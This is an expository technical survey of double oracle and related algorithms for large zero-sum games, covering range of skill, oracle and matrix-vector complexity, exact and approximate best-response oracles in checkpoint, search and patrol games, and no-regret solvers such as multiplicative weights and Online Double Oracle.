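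Double oracle's slowness in the worst case also reflects a limit on every algorithm that relies on best responses. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (2015) proves that, even when each oracle call takes constant time, approximately solving some N × N games takes time of order √N, up to logarithmic factors. Without oracles, the best possible time is proportional to N, so oracles can at best reduce it to its square root. With 2ᵏ strategies, that still leaves 2^(k/2) steps. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) uses a game with a pure equilibrium to obtain the same limit for algorithms that can also query payoffs.

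### The range of skill

If the number of strategies is a poor predictor of the number of iterations, some other property of a game may be a better one. *A New Algorithm for Generating Equilibria in Massive Zero-Sum Games* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch, 2007) proposes one based on how people compare games. Go players could form a long line in which each player beats everyone further back at least 75% of the time. A similar line of Monopoly players would probably be much shorter, and a line of tic-tac-toe players shorter still.

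Formally, in a symmetric zero-sum game, a list of pure or mixed strategies is ε-ranked if each one earns more than ε on average against every earlier strategy. The range of skill is the length of the longest ε-ranked list.

To get a bound in terms of this length, Zinkevich and colleagues changed which strategy each iteration adds. A best response to one mixture may do badly against other mixtures of the same strategies. Their algorithm instead adds a generalised best response, which maximises the player's worst-case payoff against the strategies found so far. This is the player's equilibrium strategy in a game where only the opponent is limited to those strategies, and it is often a mixture.

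To prove this, let εₜ be the worst payoff of the t-th strategy against all the earlier ones. Each new strategy has to do well against a larger set than the last, so εₜ never rises. As long as εₜ is above ε, every strategy found so far beats all its predecessors by more than ε, so the strategies form an ε-ranked list, which cannot be longer than the range of skill. Once εₜ is at most ε, no strategy can guarantee more than ε against the set. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of the set then loses at most ε to any opponent, which makes it a near-equilibrium strategy.

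Each iteration of Zinkevich and colleagues' algorithm takes more computation than an iteration of the double oracle algorithm. They compute a generalised best response by running half of the double oracle algorithm, keeping one player's set of strategies fixed while an oracle adds strategies for the other. In theory, that inner run could generate every pure strategy. They also describe a linear program for the same step that avoids this risk. Its size depends mainly on how many situations a single player can distinguish.

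The algorithm was tested on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with fixed bet sizes and more than 1.3 × 10¹⁵ possible card sequences. A simplified version sorted each player's cards into five classes of strength in each of the four betting rounds, giving 625 class sequences per player, and allowed at most three bets per round. Storing one strategy for this version takes about 17 megabytes, whereas its full linear program would need almost 11 gigabytes. After 298 iterations, the algorithm's strategy was within about 0.01 small bets per hand of optimal, where a small bet is the lowest permitted wager. This strategy was the first near-equilibrium for a version of the game that kept all four rounds.

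The solution also performed reasonably well outside the simplified game. Against an opponent with the full betting rules and ten classes of strength per round, its worst-case loss was about 0.065 small bets per hand. In matches against the programs from a 2006 poker competition, it won an average of 0.34 small bets per hand, compared with 0.28 for the best of those programs.

### How long the line can be

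A range of skill of a few hundred for this poker game would explain the 298 iterations well, but Zinkevich and colleagues had no way to compute it. *On Range of Skill* (Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, 2008) gives ways to estimate it, and the estimates are enormous.

They first extended the definition to games in which the two players have different roles. Each entry in the list is a pair of strategies, one for each role, and a later pair must earn at least ε on average when it plays an earlier pair once in each role. For tic-tac-toe with ε = 1, which means that a later pair must win every game, they found that the range of skill is between 104,615 and 131,840. Lowering ε can only make the list longer.

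The upper limit comes from counting the ways a game can end. If a pair A playing against itself reaches the same final position as a pair B playing against itself, then A and B also reach that position when they play each other, whichever moves first. The same role wins both games, so neither pair can win in both roles, and they cannot be in the same list. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible courses of play, and 131,840 endings remain after Hansen and colleagues trim the parts of the tree where the result is already decided.

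The lower bound on tic-tac-toe's range of skill comes from putting the game's endings in order and building a pair of strategies around each one. Each pair aims for its own ending if it can, and otherwise plays for a win or a loss depending on where in the order the game has gone. Some endings are excluded because this construction might fail for them. Among the 104,615 that remain, the pair with the later ending always wins, so tic-tac-toe contains a contest in which the larger of two numbers wins. Zinkevich and colleagues had noted in a footnote that such a contest has a long range of skill despite being trivial for people. Most of the length comes from strategies that deliberately lose in half of all positions, which the definition allows but a real line of players would not include.

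For the simplified poker game, Hansen and colleagues find a range of skill of at least 1,470/ε. At the accuracy that the 298 iterations achieved, this is at least 294,000, almost a thousand times the actual number, and the true range may be far larger. They also prove that the range can be doubly exponential in the depth of a balanced game tree. They conclude that the algorithm is very attractive in practice but that the range of skill does not convincingly explain why. The bound is valid, but it is the length of the longest possible list, which the algorithm need not follow. For tic-tac-toe with ε = 1, the algorithm could take as many iterations as the longest list has entries if it started with the weakest pair on that list, but it would take only one if it started with a mixture of every strategy.

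### Why are real runs short?

There is still no good explanation for why real runs are short. A small equilibrium support cannot be the only reason, because the support has size one in the bigger-number game. The number of strategies does not predict the length of a run well either. On the largest road map, the opponent had up to 2 × 10²⁸ attack plans, but the run took only 140 iterations. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) states that some variants that use no-regret learning have a bound on the gap of order √(k ln k/T) after T rounds, but k is the number of strategies in the final set, which is what needs explaining.

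One plausible reason is that best responses in practical games are useful against more than the mixture that produced them. A route that avoids three likely sensor positions often works reasonably well against many other positions. In the bigger-number game, by contrast, each new number is good only until the opponent finds the next one. Nobody has proved a theorem that uses this difference to predict the length of a run. Published runs may also be a favourable sample, since researchers have less to report when a run does not finish.

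### Learning every payoff at once

Algorithms that receive more information at each step have much better guarantees. A matrix-vector query multiplies the payoff matrix by one mixture from each player. It returns the expected payoff for every row against the column player's mixture and for every column against the row player's mixture, instead of only the best row and the best column.

The number of queries depends on the accuracy ε and only logarithmically on the size of the matrix. With payments between −1 and 1, a simple method called multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards strategies that have done well, needs order 1/ε² queries. Arkadi Nemirovski and Yurii Nesterov reduced this to order 1/ε about two decades ago. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) made the first improvement since then, to order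 ε^(−8/9). Their later paper, *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (2026), reaches order ε^(−2/3). For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give a million, 1,000, 464 and 100 queries.

The last figure is close to the best possible. *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2024) proves a matching lower bound for deterministic algorithms on large enough matrices. It also proves that algorithms able to multiply the matrix from only one side cannot beat order 1/ε². *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games* (Wu and Fang, 2026) extends the ε^(−2/3) bound to randomised algorithms. An automated AI research system did nearly all the work for that paper.

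In the bigger-number game with 2³⁰ numbers, the first query, with both players at 0, shows that all the other numbers beat 0, so multiplicative weights can start moving probability to all of them at once. The double oracle algorithm gets only the best response, 1, and takes about a billion iterations to find the rest. But multiplicative weights needs a list of about a billion payoffs for each player from that query. In the 20-junction checkpoint game, the attacker's list would have 6.6 × 10¹⁸ entries, one for each route, whereas a best-response oracle returns a single route.

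## Computing best responses: exact, approximate and merely better

A best-response oracle is only useful if it is fast. Most of the oracles described so far are fast because they use shortest-path algorithms or scan a short list. In many security games, however, finding a best response is a hard optimisation problem, and the oracles take most of the running time. The difficulty often depends on whether the payoff is a sum over the parts of a strategy, such as the roads on a route.

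### Oracles that already exist

*Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2017) introduces its methods with a simple search game. A hider puts an object in one of n boxes, and a searcher opens the boxes in some order, each at a known cost, until the object is found. The searcher is the row player and has n! pure strategies, about 3.6 million with ten boxes.

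Suppose that the object is in box i with probability xᵢ and that opening box i costs cᵢ. Take two boxes, i and j, that the searcher opens consecutively. Opening i first wastes cᵢ if the object is in j, so the expected waste is cᵢxⱼ. Opening j first wastes cⱼxᵢ in expectation. The searcher should therefore open i first if xᵢ/cᵢ is greater than xⱼ/cⱼ, so sorting the boxes by this ratio, from highest to lowest, gives a best response. The hider's optimal mixture makes the probabilities proportional to the costs, so all the ratios are equal and every order has the same expected cost.

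Planning software can serve as an oracle for more complicated strategies. Given a set of possible actions, their costs and a goal, a general-purpose program called a cost-optimal planner finds the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (Horčík, Torralba and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which one player chooses a plan and the other chooses the action costs from a finite list. The first player's oracle is an ordinary planner that receives the expected cost of each action, and the opponent's oracle tries every entry on the list. These games generalize McMahan and colleagues' robot problem by replacing the map with any planning task.

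In one of these games, a ranger patrols a national park and a poacher sets a snare somewhere in it. The ranger's cost is the distance travelled, plus a penalty if the patrol misses the snare. No single move incurs the penalty for leaving a location unvisited, so the model adds a second phase after the patrol, with an action that checks off each location. This action has zero cost if the ranger visited the location, and otherwise its cost is the expected penalty. The total cost is then the sum of the action costs, but the planner has to keep track of which locations the ranger has visited, which enlarges the search.

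With the best of three planners and a limit of 30 minutes, the double oracle algorithm solved 125 of the 146 games for which the planner could find any plan. It solved 85 of 90 patrol games. It took 18 iterations on average, and the final mixtures contained about five patrols and seven snare locations. The planner used almost all of the computing time and became slower as a run approached equilibrium. By then the opponent's mixture spreads different penalties over many actions, and varied penalties can make a planner's search harder. A planner's speed on the original task may therefore be a poor guide to its speed late in a run.

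### The checkpoint game

In the Mumbai checkpoint game, the defender (the row player) places k checkpoints on roads. The attacker (the column player) chooses a route from one of several starting points to one of several targets of unequal worth. If the route avoids every checkpoint, the attacker gains the target's worth and the defender loses it. Otherwise, both payoffs are zero.

*Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) shows that when both players move through a network, the difficulty of computing a solution depends on whether repeated encounters count. If the attacker incurs a penalty for every encounter, a linear program of modest size solves the whole game. If the first encounter ends the attack, so that a second checkpoint on the same route adds nothing, even a best response is NP-hard to compute. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also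 solve a large class of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody knows such an algorithm.

Jain and colleagues prove that computing a best response in the checkpoint game is NP-hard for both players. The defender knows the probability of each attack route and must choose k roads that block as much of the expected loss as possible. They show that an efficient method for this would also solve set cover, an NP-hard problem that asks whether some k sets in a given collection together contain every element.

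A set-cover problem can be turned into a road network with a start, a middle junction and a target. Each element has its own road from the start to the junction and another from the junction to the target. Each set has a loop road that starts and ends at the junction. The attacker mixes over one route per element, which uses the element's two roads and goes round the loop of every set that contains the element. A checkpoint on a loop blocks the routes of all the elements in that set, and a checkpoint anywhere else blocks only one route. The defender can therefore stop every attack with k checkpoints exactly when k sets cover all the elements. For example, the sets {1, 2} and {1, 3} cover the elements 1, 2 and 3, so checkpoints on their two loops stop all three routes.

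The proof relies on k growing with the problem. With one or two checkpoints, the defender can simply try every placement.

The attacker's problem is like finding a shortest path, except that the risk added by each road depends on the roads already taken. Suppose that one way to reach a junction is covered by a placement that the defender uses with probability 0.2, and another way is covered by a different placement, used with probability 0.25. The first way is safer as far as the junction. But if the second placement also covers the only road onward, the total risk is 0.45 by the first way and still 0.25 by the second. Dijkstra's algorithm would miss the safer route because it would discard the second way at the junction.

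The hardness proof for the attacker uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives. The network is a chain of stages. At the stage for a clause, the attacker takes one of three roads, labelled with the clause's alternatives. At the stage for a variable, the attacker takes one of two roads, labelled with that variable being true or being false. The defender has one placement per label, covering every road with that label, and all placements are equally likely. Every route meets at least half of the placements, because the attacker must pick true or false for each variable. It meets exactly half only if the attacker's choices never contradict each other, and such a route describes a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

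### RUGGED: exact oracles by integer programming

Jain and colleagues' algorithm, RUGGED, is the double oracle algorithm with an integer program for each oracle. Let wⱼ be the probability of attack route j multiplied by the worth of its target. The defender's oracle solves

maximise Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ
subject to zⱼ ≤ the number of checkpoints on route j,
at most k checkpoints in total, and 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1.

Each road has a zero-one variable, which is 1 if the road has a checkpoint. The variable zⱼ records whether the placement blocks route j. It does not need to be declared a whole number, because the solver will raise it to 1 whenever a checkpoint blocks the route.

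The attacker's oracle solves one integer program per target. In each program, zero-one variables select the roads that form a route, and another variable for each of the defender's placements must be 1 if the route meets that placement. The program minimises the total probability of the placements that the route meets. The oracle then picks the target with the highest expected gain.

Neither program lists the player's own strategies, and each adds variables only for the strategies in the opponent's current mixture. On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 junctions, the attacker has at least 10¹² routes and the defender has about 10¹⁰ ways to place four checkpoints. RUGGED took 17 seconds to find the best strategy with one checkpoint, 10 minutes with two, 34 minutes with three, and 9.5 hours with four.

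The oracles take most of this time, and the linear program for the restricted game takes much less. Stopping early saves some time. On an artificial network with 50 junctions and two checkpoints, the gap fell to 1% of the largest possible payoff after about 210 iterations, while the exact optimum took 310.

### Why RANGER's shortcut fails

RANGER, an earlier method from 2010, avoids hard oracles by choosing the probability that each road has a checkpoint. It estimates the chance of stopping an attack on a route by adding up the probabilities of the route's roads. This gives a small linear program. But the sum counts a placement twice if it has two checkpoints on the same route, so RANGER overestimates the chance of stopping the attack.

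Jain and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of four roads. Three parallel roads lead from the start to a target worth 1, and a single road continues from there to a target worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints. RANGER covers each parallel road with probability 3/5 and the last road with probability 1/5. It predicts that the checkpoints will stop the attacker with probability 3/5 on the way to the nearer target and 4/5 on the way to the farther one, so the expected loss is 2/5 either way.

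No mixture of placements achieves this. With probability 4/5, the last road is open and both checkpoints are on parallel roads, leaving one of the three open. An attacker who picks a parallel road at random therefore reaches the farther target with probability 4/15, for an expected gain of 8/15, or about 0.53. The defender could have limited the expected loss to 4/9, or about 0.44, by putting both checkpoints on random parallel roads with probability 2/3. The rest of the time, the defender would guard the last road and one random parallel road.

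RANGER's loss in this example is 8/15 if the last road's checkpoint is paired evenly with checkpoints on all three parallel roads, which agrees with the paper's general formula. The paper's figure for the example, 4/5 or more, is too high. A loss of 4/5 occurs only if the last road's checkpoint is always paired with one on the same parallel road, which the attacker can then exploit.

The general formula shows that the error can grow without limit. If the farther target is worth H instead of 2, RANGER leaves the last road open more than half the time, so the attacker reaches the farther target with probability at least 1/6 and the defender loses more than H/6. A defender who always guards the last road and one random parallel road loses at most 2/3, however large H is. With H = 100, RANGER's loss is at least 16.9, about 25 times as much.

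RANGER also did badly on real maps. In tests with two checkpoints and three targets worth 500 on average, its strategy was suboptimal in 90% of trials on a 45-junction map of Mumbai and in every trial on a 129-junction map. The defender's extra loss averaged 215 on the smaller map and 250 on the larger one.

### Better responses first

The double oracle algorithm does not need a best response in every iteration. Any strategy that improves on the restricted value enlarges the restricted game, because the restricted equilibrium already does at least as well as every strategy in the set. The proof that the final answer is an equilibrium uses best responses only in the last iteration, to show that neither player can improve.

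Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (2013), build their algorithm SNARES on this fact. In each iteration, it first runs a fast heuristic for each player. If the heuristic finds a strategy that improves on the restricted value by more than 0.001, SNARES adds it. Otherwise, SNARES calls the exact integer program for that player. It stops only when both exact oracles fail to find a worthwhile improvement, so the result is as reliable as RUGGED's. However, the payoff of a merely better response does not bound the value of the game, because a best response might have done better.

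The defender's greedy heuristic repeatedly puts a checkpoint on the road whose unblocked attack routes have the greatest total weight, until it has placed all k. Suppose there are six equally weighted routes, and one road carries routes 1 to 3, a second carries 4 to 6, and a third carries 2 to 5. With two checkpoints, the heuristic chooses the third road first because it blocks four routes, then either of the others, and blocks five in total. The best placement uses the first two roads and blocks all six.

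The greedy placement always prevents at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the loss that the best placement would prevent. At any point, adding all k roads of the best placement would eliminate the remaining shortfall relative to that placement, so at least one of those roads would eliminate at least 1/k of it. Each greedy choice does at least as well as that road. After k choices, the shortfall is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size, which is less than 1/e of it.

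A similar guarantee holds for the whole game if the attacker uses the exact oracle but the defender never does. The defender's final expected loss is then at most about 63% of the value of the game plus about 37% of what the final attack mixture would gain with no checkpoints. This guarantee is weak when a defender who plays well would lose very little. For example, if the value is 100 and the final attack mixture would gain 1,000 with no checkpoints, the bound is about 431.

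The attacker's heuristic is a version of Dijkstra's algorithm. For each junction, it records which placements the route there has met, so it never counts a placement twice. But it keeps only one route to each junction, so it can still discard the better one, as in the example above, and it has no proven guarantee.

In tests on random road networks with 50 junctions, SNARES needed the exact oracle in only 1.7% of iterations for the defender and 15.8% for the attacker. It also starts with a set of strategies designed for the most valuable target. If that were the only target, the best defence would be to place the checkpoints uniformly at random on a minimum cut, the smallest set of roads that separates the start from the target. With k checkpoints and m roads in the cut, every route meets a checkpoint with probability at least k/m. The defender cannot do better, because there are m routes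 that share no roads, and an attacker who picks one of them at random is caught with probability at most k/m. SNARES samples checkpoint placements from this cut and, for each placement, adds the shortest attack route that avoids the checkpoints.

The table shows average times on random networks with three checkpoints.

| Version | 50 junctions, 5 targets (s) | 150 junctions, 3 targets (s) |
|---|---|---|
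| RUGGED | 329.69 | 6,021.08 |
| With minimum-cut start only | 76.67 | 4,152.80 |
| With better responses only | 4.46 | 19.58 |
| With both (SNARES) | not given | 6.53 |

Better responses account for most of the gain. A well-chosen starting set also helps, but starting the 50-junction games with random placements increased the time from 330 to 435 seconds. In earlier tests of RUGGED, several starting sets, including ones based on minimum cuts and on RANGER's solution, gave no significant benefit. Some of these runs were slower because every extra strategy makes the restricted game larger.

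SNARES also made much larger maps feasible. On the 252-junction map with four checkpoints, it took 31 seconds, while RUGGED took nine and a half hours. RUGGED's time comes from the 2011 tests, so faster hardware may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain a factor of more than 1,000. SNARES also solved the game on the whole city's road network, which has 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets.

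| Checkpoints | 4 targets (s) | 8 targets (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 27 |
| 5 | 1,209 | 7,289 |
| 10 | 27 | 130 |
| 15 | 13 | 101 |

Games with five checkpoints are the hardest, even though there are far more ways to place 15. Jain and colleagues expected this pattern from earlier work on security games. This is probably because one checkpoint leaves the defender few useful options, and many checkpoints can close off the most valuable targets. With a number in between, both players have to mix over many strategies.

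A simpler way to get a better response is to interrupt the exact oracle. In tests on the street network of Lower Manhattan, Černý and colleagues stopped each integer program after one second and used the best solution found. Some runs were about three times as fast, and the final restricted games were almost the same size. They also tried deleting weak strategies, tightening the integer programs and tuning the solver, but only the inexact responses helped consistently.

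### What an inexact oracle costs

If the exact oracle is too slow even for a final check, the algorithm has to stop on the word of an approximate one. The resulting error is easy to bound. Let v be the value of the last restricted game and let p and q be its equilibrium mixtures. Suppose that the row oracle returns a row r that costs at most δ₁ more than the best response to q, and the column oracle returns a column c that earns at most δ₂ less than the best response to p. The algorithm stops when neither improves on v by more than ε:

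M(r, q) ≥ v − ε and M(p, c) ≤ v + ε.

The true best responses could be better than these by δ₁ and δ₂, so the true bounds satisfy

lower ≥ v − ε − δ₁ and upper ≤ v + ε + δ₂.

Subtracting one from the other gives

gap ≤ 2ε + δ₁ + δ₂.

This bound depends only on the last pair of oracle calls. Errors in earlier calls can make the run longer or change which strategies it adds.

The four-target game shows that the bound can be exact. In the third iteration of the earlier run, the restricted value was 40/9 and the attacker's best response earned 5. An attacker's oracle with an error of up to 5/9 could miss this response and return an attack already in the restricted game. The run would then stop with a gap of 5/9, which equals the bound when δ₂ = 5/9 and there are no other errors.

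An error in one player's oracle weakens the other player's guarantee. A defender who uses p could lose as much as v + ε + δ₂, where δ₂ is the error of the attacker's oracle. If only one oracle can be exact, a cautious defender should therefore make it the attacker's. The defender's mixture may then be far from optimal, but its worst case is known.

The oracle's error can sometimes be bounded as well. An integer-programming solver that stops early gives an upper bound on how much better any other solution could be, and this bound can serve as δ. An approximation algorithm has a proven approximation ratio, while an oracle trained by reinforcement learning usually has neither guarantee.

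Halvorson, Conitzer and Parr, in *Multi-Step Multi-Sensor Hider-Seeker Games* (2009), prove a guarantee in the form of a ratio. A hider moves through a network for a fixed number of steps, and a seeker aims c cameras in each step. The payoff is the probability that a camera sees the hider. Computing either player's best response is NP-hard even with a single camera, if there is more than one step. An integer program is fast enough for the hider but not for the seeker. The seeker's oracle is instead a greedy method that repeatedly adds the camera view most likely to catch a hider whom the other cameras would miss.

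This greedy method achieves at least half of the best possible probability. The 63% guarantee for checkpoints does not carry over, because the seeker cannot move a camera from one step to another. When the run stops, the seeker's mixture does at least as well against the hider's mixture as the greedy response does, and therefore at least half as well as the best response. The best response finds the hider with probability at least equal to the value of the game, so the seeker's final mixture guarantees at least half of that value.

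Measured results were much better than this. On a 100 by 100 grid with three steps, the greedy oracle led to solutions in minutes instead of hours, and Halvorson and colleagues describe these solutions as near optimal. They also saved a lot of time by calling only one oracle per iteration, that of the player whose previous best response was furthest from the restricted game's value.

### Approximate oracles without a restricted game

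None of these guarantees limits the number of iterations. Hellerstein and colleagues limit it by replacing the restricted game with multiplicative weights. Their method applies when one player has a short list of n strategies and the other has an oracle, as in the single-oracle method.

In the box game, the hider starts with equal probabilities for all boxes. In each round, the searcher's oracle returns an order, and the hider shifts probability towards the boxes that this order reaches late and at high cost. The searcher's final strategy is a weighted mixture of all the orders returned. The hider's final strategy is the mixture from the round in which the searcher's response had the highest cost.

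If the loss from the oracle's response is always at most α times the smallest possible, both final strategies are within a factor of α(1 + ε) of optimal. The method takes at most on the order of αn ln n/ε² rounds. A second method, based on the ellipsoid algorithm for linear programming, removes the factor of 1 + ε, but it is only of theoretical interest because the ellipsoid algorithm is too slow in practice.

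These results turn known approximation algorithms into strategies. Suppose the searcher can open some boxes only after others. Finding the best order is then an NP-hard scheduling problem, but fast algorithms come within a factor of 2. Both players can therefore find strategies within a factor of 2 of optimal in polynomial time. No such result was available for the game in which the searcher has to find two hidden objects, because the difficulty of that best-response problem was still unknown when the paper appeared.

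The factor of n in the number of rounds is unavoidable when accuracy is measured as a ratio. An example is the n × n game in which the row player pays n if both players choose the same number and 1 otherwise. Mixing evenly over all n rows gives a value just under 2. A row player who uses only s rows plays one of them with probability at least 1/s, and so can lose at least n/s in expectation. Staying within 10% of the value therefore takes almost half the rows. Supports of order log N were enough earlier because error was measured as a fraction of the payoff range, which in this game is much larger than the value.

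In tests on games with ten boxes and a tolerance of 10%, the method reached the required accuracy after about 300 rounds on average, but the stopping rule from the proof did not halt it until about round 6,900. The tests compared it only with an older version of multiplicative weights, so we cannot tell from them whether the double oracle algorithm would have been faster.

### Learning where to start from related games

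CAP-DO, Wang and colleagues' method for learning which strategies to start with, can reduce the number of oracle calls when a defender has to solve many related games.

If no payoff changes by more than δ, each player's best-response payoff against a fixed mixture also changes by at most δ, so the gap of an old solution grows by at most 2δ. The old mixtures may therefore still be good enough after a small change, but a larger change may alter which strategies are useful, and CAP-DO then has to predict them.

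For each player, CAP-DO trains a ranking model to identify useful strategies from features of the game, such as the total value of the inspected targets, the cost and effectiveness of the inspections, and how well pairs of attacks work together. In the training data, a strategy counts as useful if an oracle added it during an earlier run or if it has positive probability in that run's final mixture. For a new game, CAP-DO scores every strategy and starts with the highest-ranked ones.

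In the largest tests, with 9,880 strategies per player and up to ten rounds of additions, CAP-DO averaged 4.4 oracle calls per game. A hand-written rule averaged 9.3, and reusing strategies from earlier games without a trained model averaged about 14. Each check takes one call per player, so 4.4 calls correspond to just over one round of additions after the first check.

Much of the benefit comes from knowing the current payoffs. In games with 4,060 strategies per player, a model trained without them could only propose strategies that had been useful in general. On average, it needed almost four more rounds than the full model.

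The exact oracles are still necessary because the proposals alone can be badly wrong. In games with 560 strategies per player, Wang and colleagues tried accepting the equilibrium of the first restricted game without adding any strategies. In the worst 5% of cases, the gap was at least 10% of the payoff scale with the better model and at least 53% with a simpler one. When the oracles checked the result, the 53% fell to about 4%.

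Larger starting sets bring diminishing returns here too. In the same small games, increasing the number of proposals from 10 to 50 per player cut the average number of rounds from 1.9 to 0.16 and the time from 0.10 to 0.024 seconds. With 100 proposals, hardly any additions were needed, but the time rose slightly, to 0.028 seconds.

Scoring the strategies takes about 0.12 seconds per new game in the largest tests. Training takes only 13 seconds if the earlier runs already exist, so an organisation that already solves such games can quickly save more time than it spends on training. Both the ranking models and the oracles in these tests go through the full list of strategies. This is easy with 9,880 strategies but impossible with the 10¹⁰ placements on the map of southern Mumbai, where a model would have to construct promising strategies instead of ranking a list.

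## Solving the restricted game: linear programs, no-regret learning and estimated payoffs

The oracles respond to the mixed strategies returned by the restricted game's solver, so those mixtures determine which strategies enter the game next. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, describe how changing the solver changes the algorithm. If the solver returns each player's latest strategy, the players take turns best-responding, which led to a cycle in the four-target game. If it puts equal probability on every strategy found so far, the result is essentially fictitious play. If it returns an exact equilibrium, the result is double oracle.

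### Exact equilibria

Linear programming finds the equilibrium of a restricted game in polynomial time, so Zhang and Sandholm attribute the whole difficulty of double oracle to the best responses and the number of iterations. The linear programs can still add up in a long run, as the restricted game grows. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses a theoretical estimate that solving a game with n strategies takes time of order n^2.38. At that rate, the linear programs in a run of 140 iterations, like the longest one on the road maps, would together take about 42 times as long as the last one alone.

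A restricted game can also have several equilibria, and the oracles may respond differently to each. In the fourth iteration of the double oracle run on four targets, the defender could guard the target worth 10 or the one worth 8, and the attacker always hit the target worth 5. Any defence that guards the target worth 10 with probability between 1/2 and 5/8 is optimal, because attacking the target worth 10 or the one worth 8 then earns at most 5.

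Suppose that the full game also contained an attack that earns 9 if the guard is at the target worth 10 and nothing if the guard is at the target worth 8. If the guard is at the target worth 10 with probability 1/2, this attack would earn 4.5 and the oracle would not return it, but with probability 5/8 it would earn 5.625 and the oracle would add it. The simplex method returns one end of the range, while an interior-point method usually returns a point inside it. Double oracle reaches an equilibrium of the full game either way, although unlucky choices can make runs much longer.

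Even a unique equilibrium of the restricted game can be a poor target for the oracles, because it is an equilibrium only among the strategies found so far. A best response to it may exploit details that disappear in the next iteration. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of double oracle methods that learn best responses, treats this as a form of overfitting. Wang and Wellman describe earlier experiments in which double oracle converged so slowly that adding random strategies sped it up substantially.

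Their remedy is to stop the solver early, once the gap within the restricted game falls below a chosen threshold. The solver uses replicator dynamics, which starts from equal probabilities and repeatedly shifts probability towards strategies that earn more than the current mixture. In Leduc poker, a six-card game that researchers often use for tests, stopping early reduced the gap in the full game much faster than computing exact equilibria did. It also outperformed double oracle in Hex, Connect Four, Go and a version of tic-tac-toe in which three in a row loses.

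Wang and Wellman find that the unfinished mixtures tend to have a smaller gap in the full game than the exact restricted equilibria, which probably explains the advantage. But *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) compares three solvers and finds that none stays ahead throughout a run. This fits the earlier result that any rule based only on the restricted game's payoffs is slow in some games.

### Regret and multiplicative weights

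Learning algorithms can choose the mixtures without solving any restricted game exactly. Suppose that two players repeat the same game for T rounds, using mixtures pₜ and qₜ in round t. The row player's regret is the total payment minus what the best single row would have paid against the same column mixtures:

regret = Σₜ M(pₜ, qₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ M(i, qₜ).

An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round tends to zero (or below) however the opponent plays.

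The multiplicative weights method gives every row a weight of 1 at the start and plays each row with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the row player updates the weights by

wₜ₊₁(i) = wₜ(i) · exp(−η M(i, qₜ)),

where η is a positive number called the learning rate. The column player uses the same formula without the minus sign. In the four-target game with η = 0.1, suppose that the attacker hits the target worth 10 in the first round. Guarding that target would have cost nothing, so its weight stays at 1, while the other three weights fall to e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The probability of guarding it rises from 0.25 to 0.48.

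*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) traces how researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory repeatedly rediscovered the multiplicative weights method. The paper calls it a soft version of fictitious play, because it favours the strategies that have done well instead of switching entirely to the best one. The exponential formula comes from Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, who applied it to games in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999).

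The regret bound follows from tracking the total weight. Let payments lie between 0 and 1, and let the row player have n rows. By Hoeffding's lemma, each round multiplies the total weight by at most exp(−η M(pₜ, qₜ) + η²/8). After T rounds, the total is therefore at most n · exp(−η × the total payment + η²T/8). It is also at least the weight of the best row, which is exp(−η × that row's total payment). Taking logarithms gives

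regret ≤ ln n/η + ηT/8,

and the best choice of η makes the right side √(T ln n/2). With a million rows and 10,000 rounds, the average regret is at most 0.026.

Now let both players use no-regret algorithms. Let p̄ and q̄ be their average mixtures and a the average payment over the T rounds. Because the expected payment is linear in the column player's mixture, a row's average payment over the rounds equals its payment against q̄. The row player's average regret is therefore a minus the lower bound that q̄ provides. Similarly, the column player's average regret is the upper bound that p̄ provides, minus a. Adding the two gives

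gap of (p̄, q̄) = sum of the two average regrets.

As the regrets shrink, the average mixtures approach equilibrium, though the mixtures in individual rounds may keep cycling. The argument also proves the minimax theorem, since the theorem's two sides cannot differ by more than the gap.

### Online Double Oracle

Multiplicative weights needs a weight for every strategy, which is impossible in the games that motivate double oracle. Dinh and colleagues keep weights only for strategies that the oracles have found. Each player starts with one strategy and repeats these steps every round:

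1. Play the mixture that multiplicative weights gives on the current set.
2. Update the average of the opponent's mixtures since this player's set last grew.
3. Call the oracle for a best response to that average.
4. If the response is new, add it, make all the weights equal again, and start a new average.

A player who ends with k strategies has gone through k periods, one for each size of the set. In a period of length Tᵢ with i strategies, the regret against the best strategy in the set is at most √(Tᵢ ln i/2). No strategy outside the set would have done better over the period, because the oracle would have returned any that did. The published proof overlooks an exception in the last round of each period, which adds at most 1 to that period's regret. Adding up the periods gives each player an average regret of order √(k ln k/T), so the gap shrinks at the same rate.

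This rate does not depend on the size of the full game, but the bound is smaller than the one for multiplicative weights on the full list only if k ln k is less than ln n. On the largest road map, which has up to 2 × 10²⁸ attack plans, k would have to be 21 or less. The main advantage is that the players store k weights instead of n.

The final k is also unknown in advance, and in the worst case it is the total number of strategies. In the bigger-number game, for example, the oracle can still raise the highest number by only one at a time. Dinh and colleagues added rows to random matrices while keeping the size of the equilibrium support fixed, and found that k rose at first and then levelled off, at a higher value for larger supports. They leave a theoretical limit on k as an open problem.

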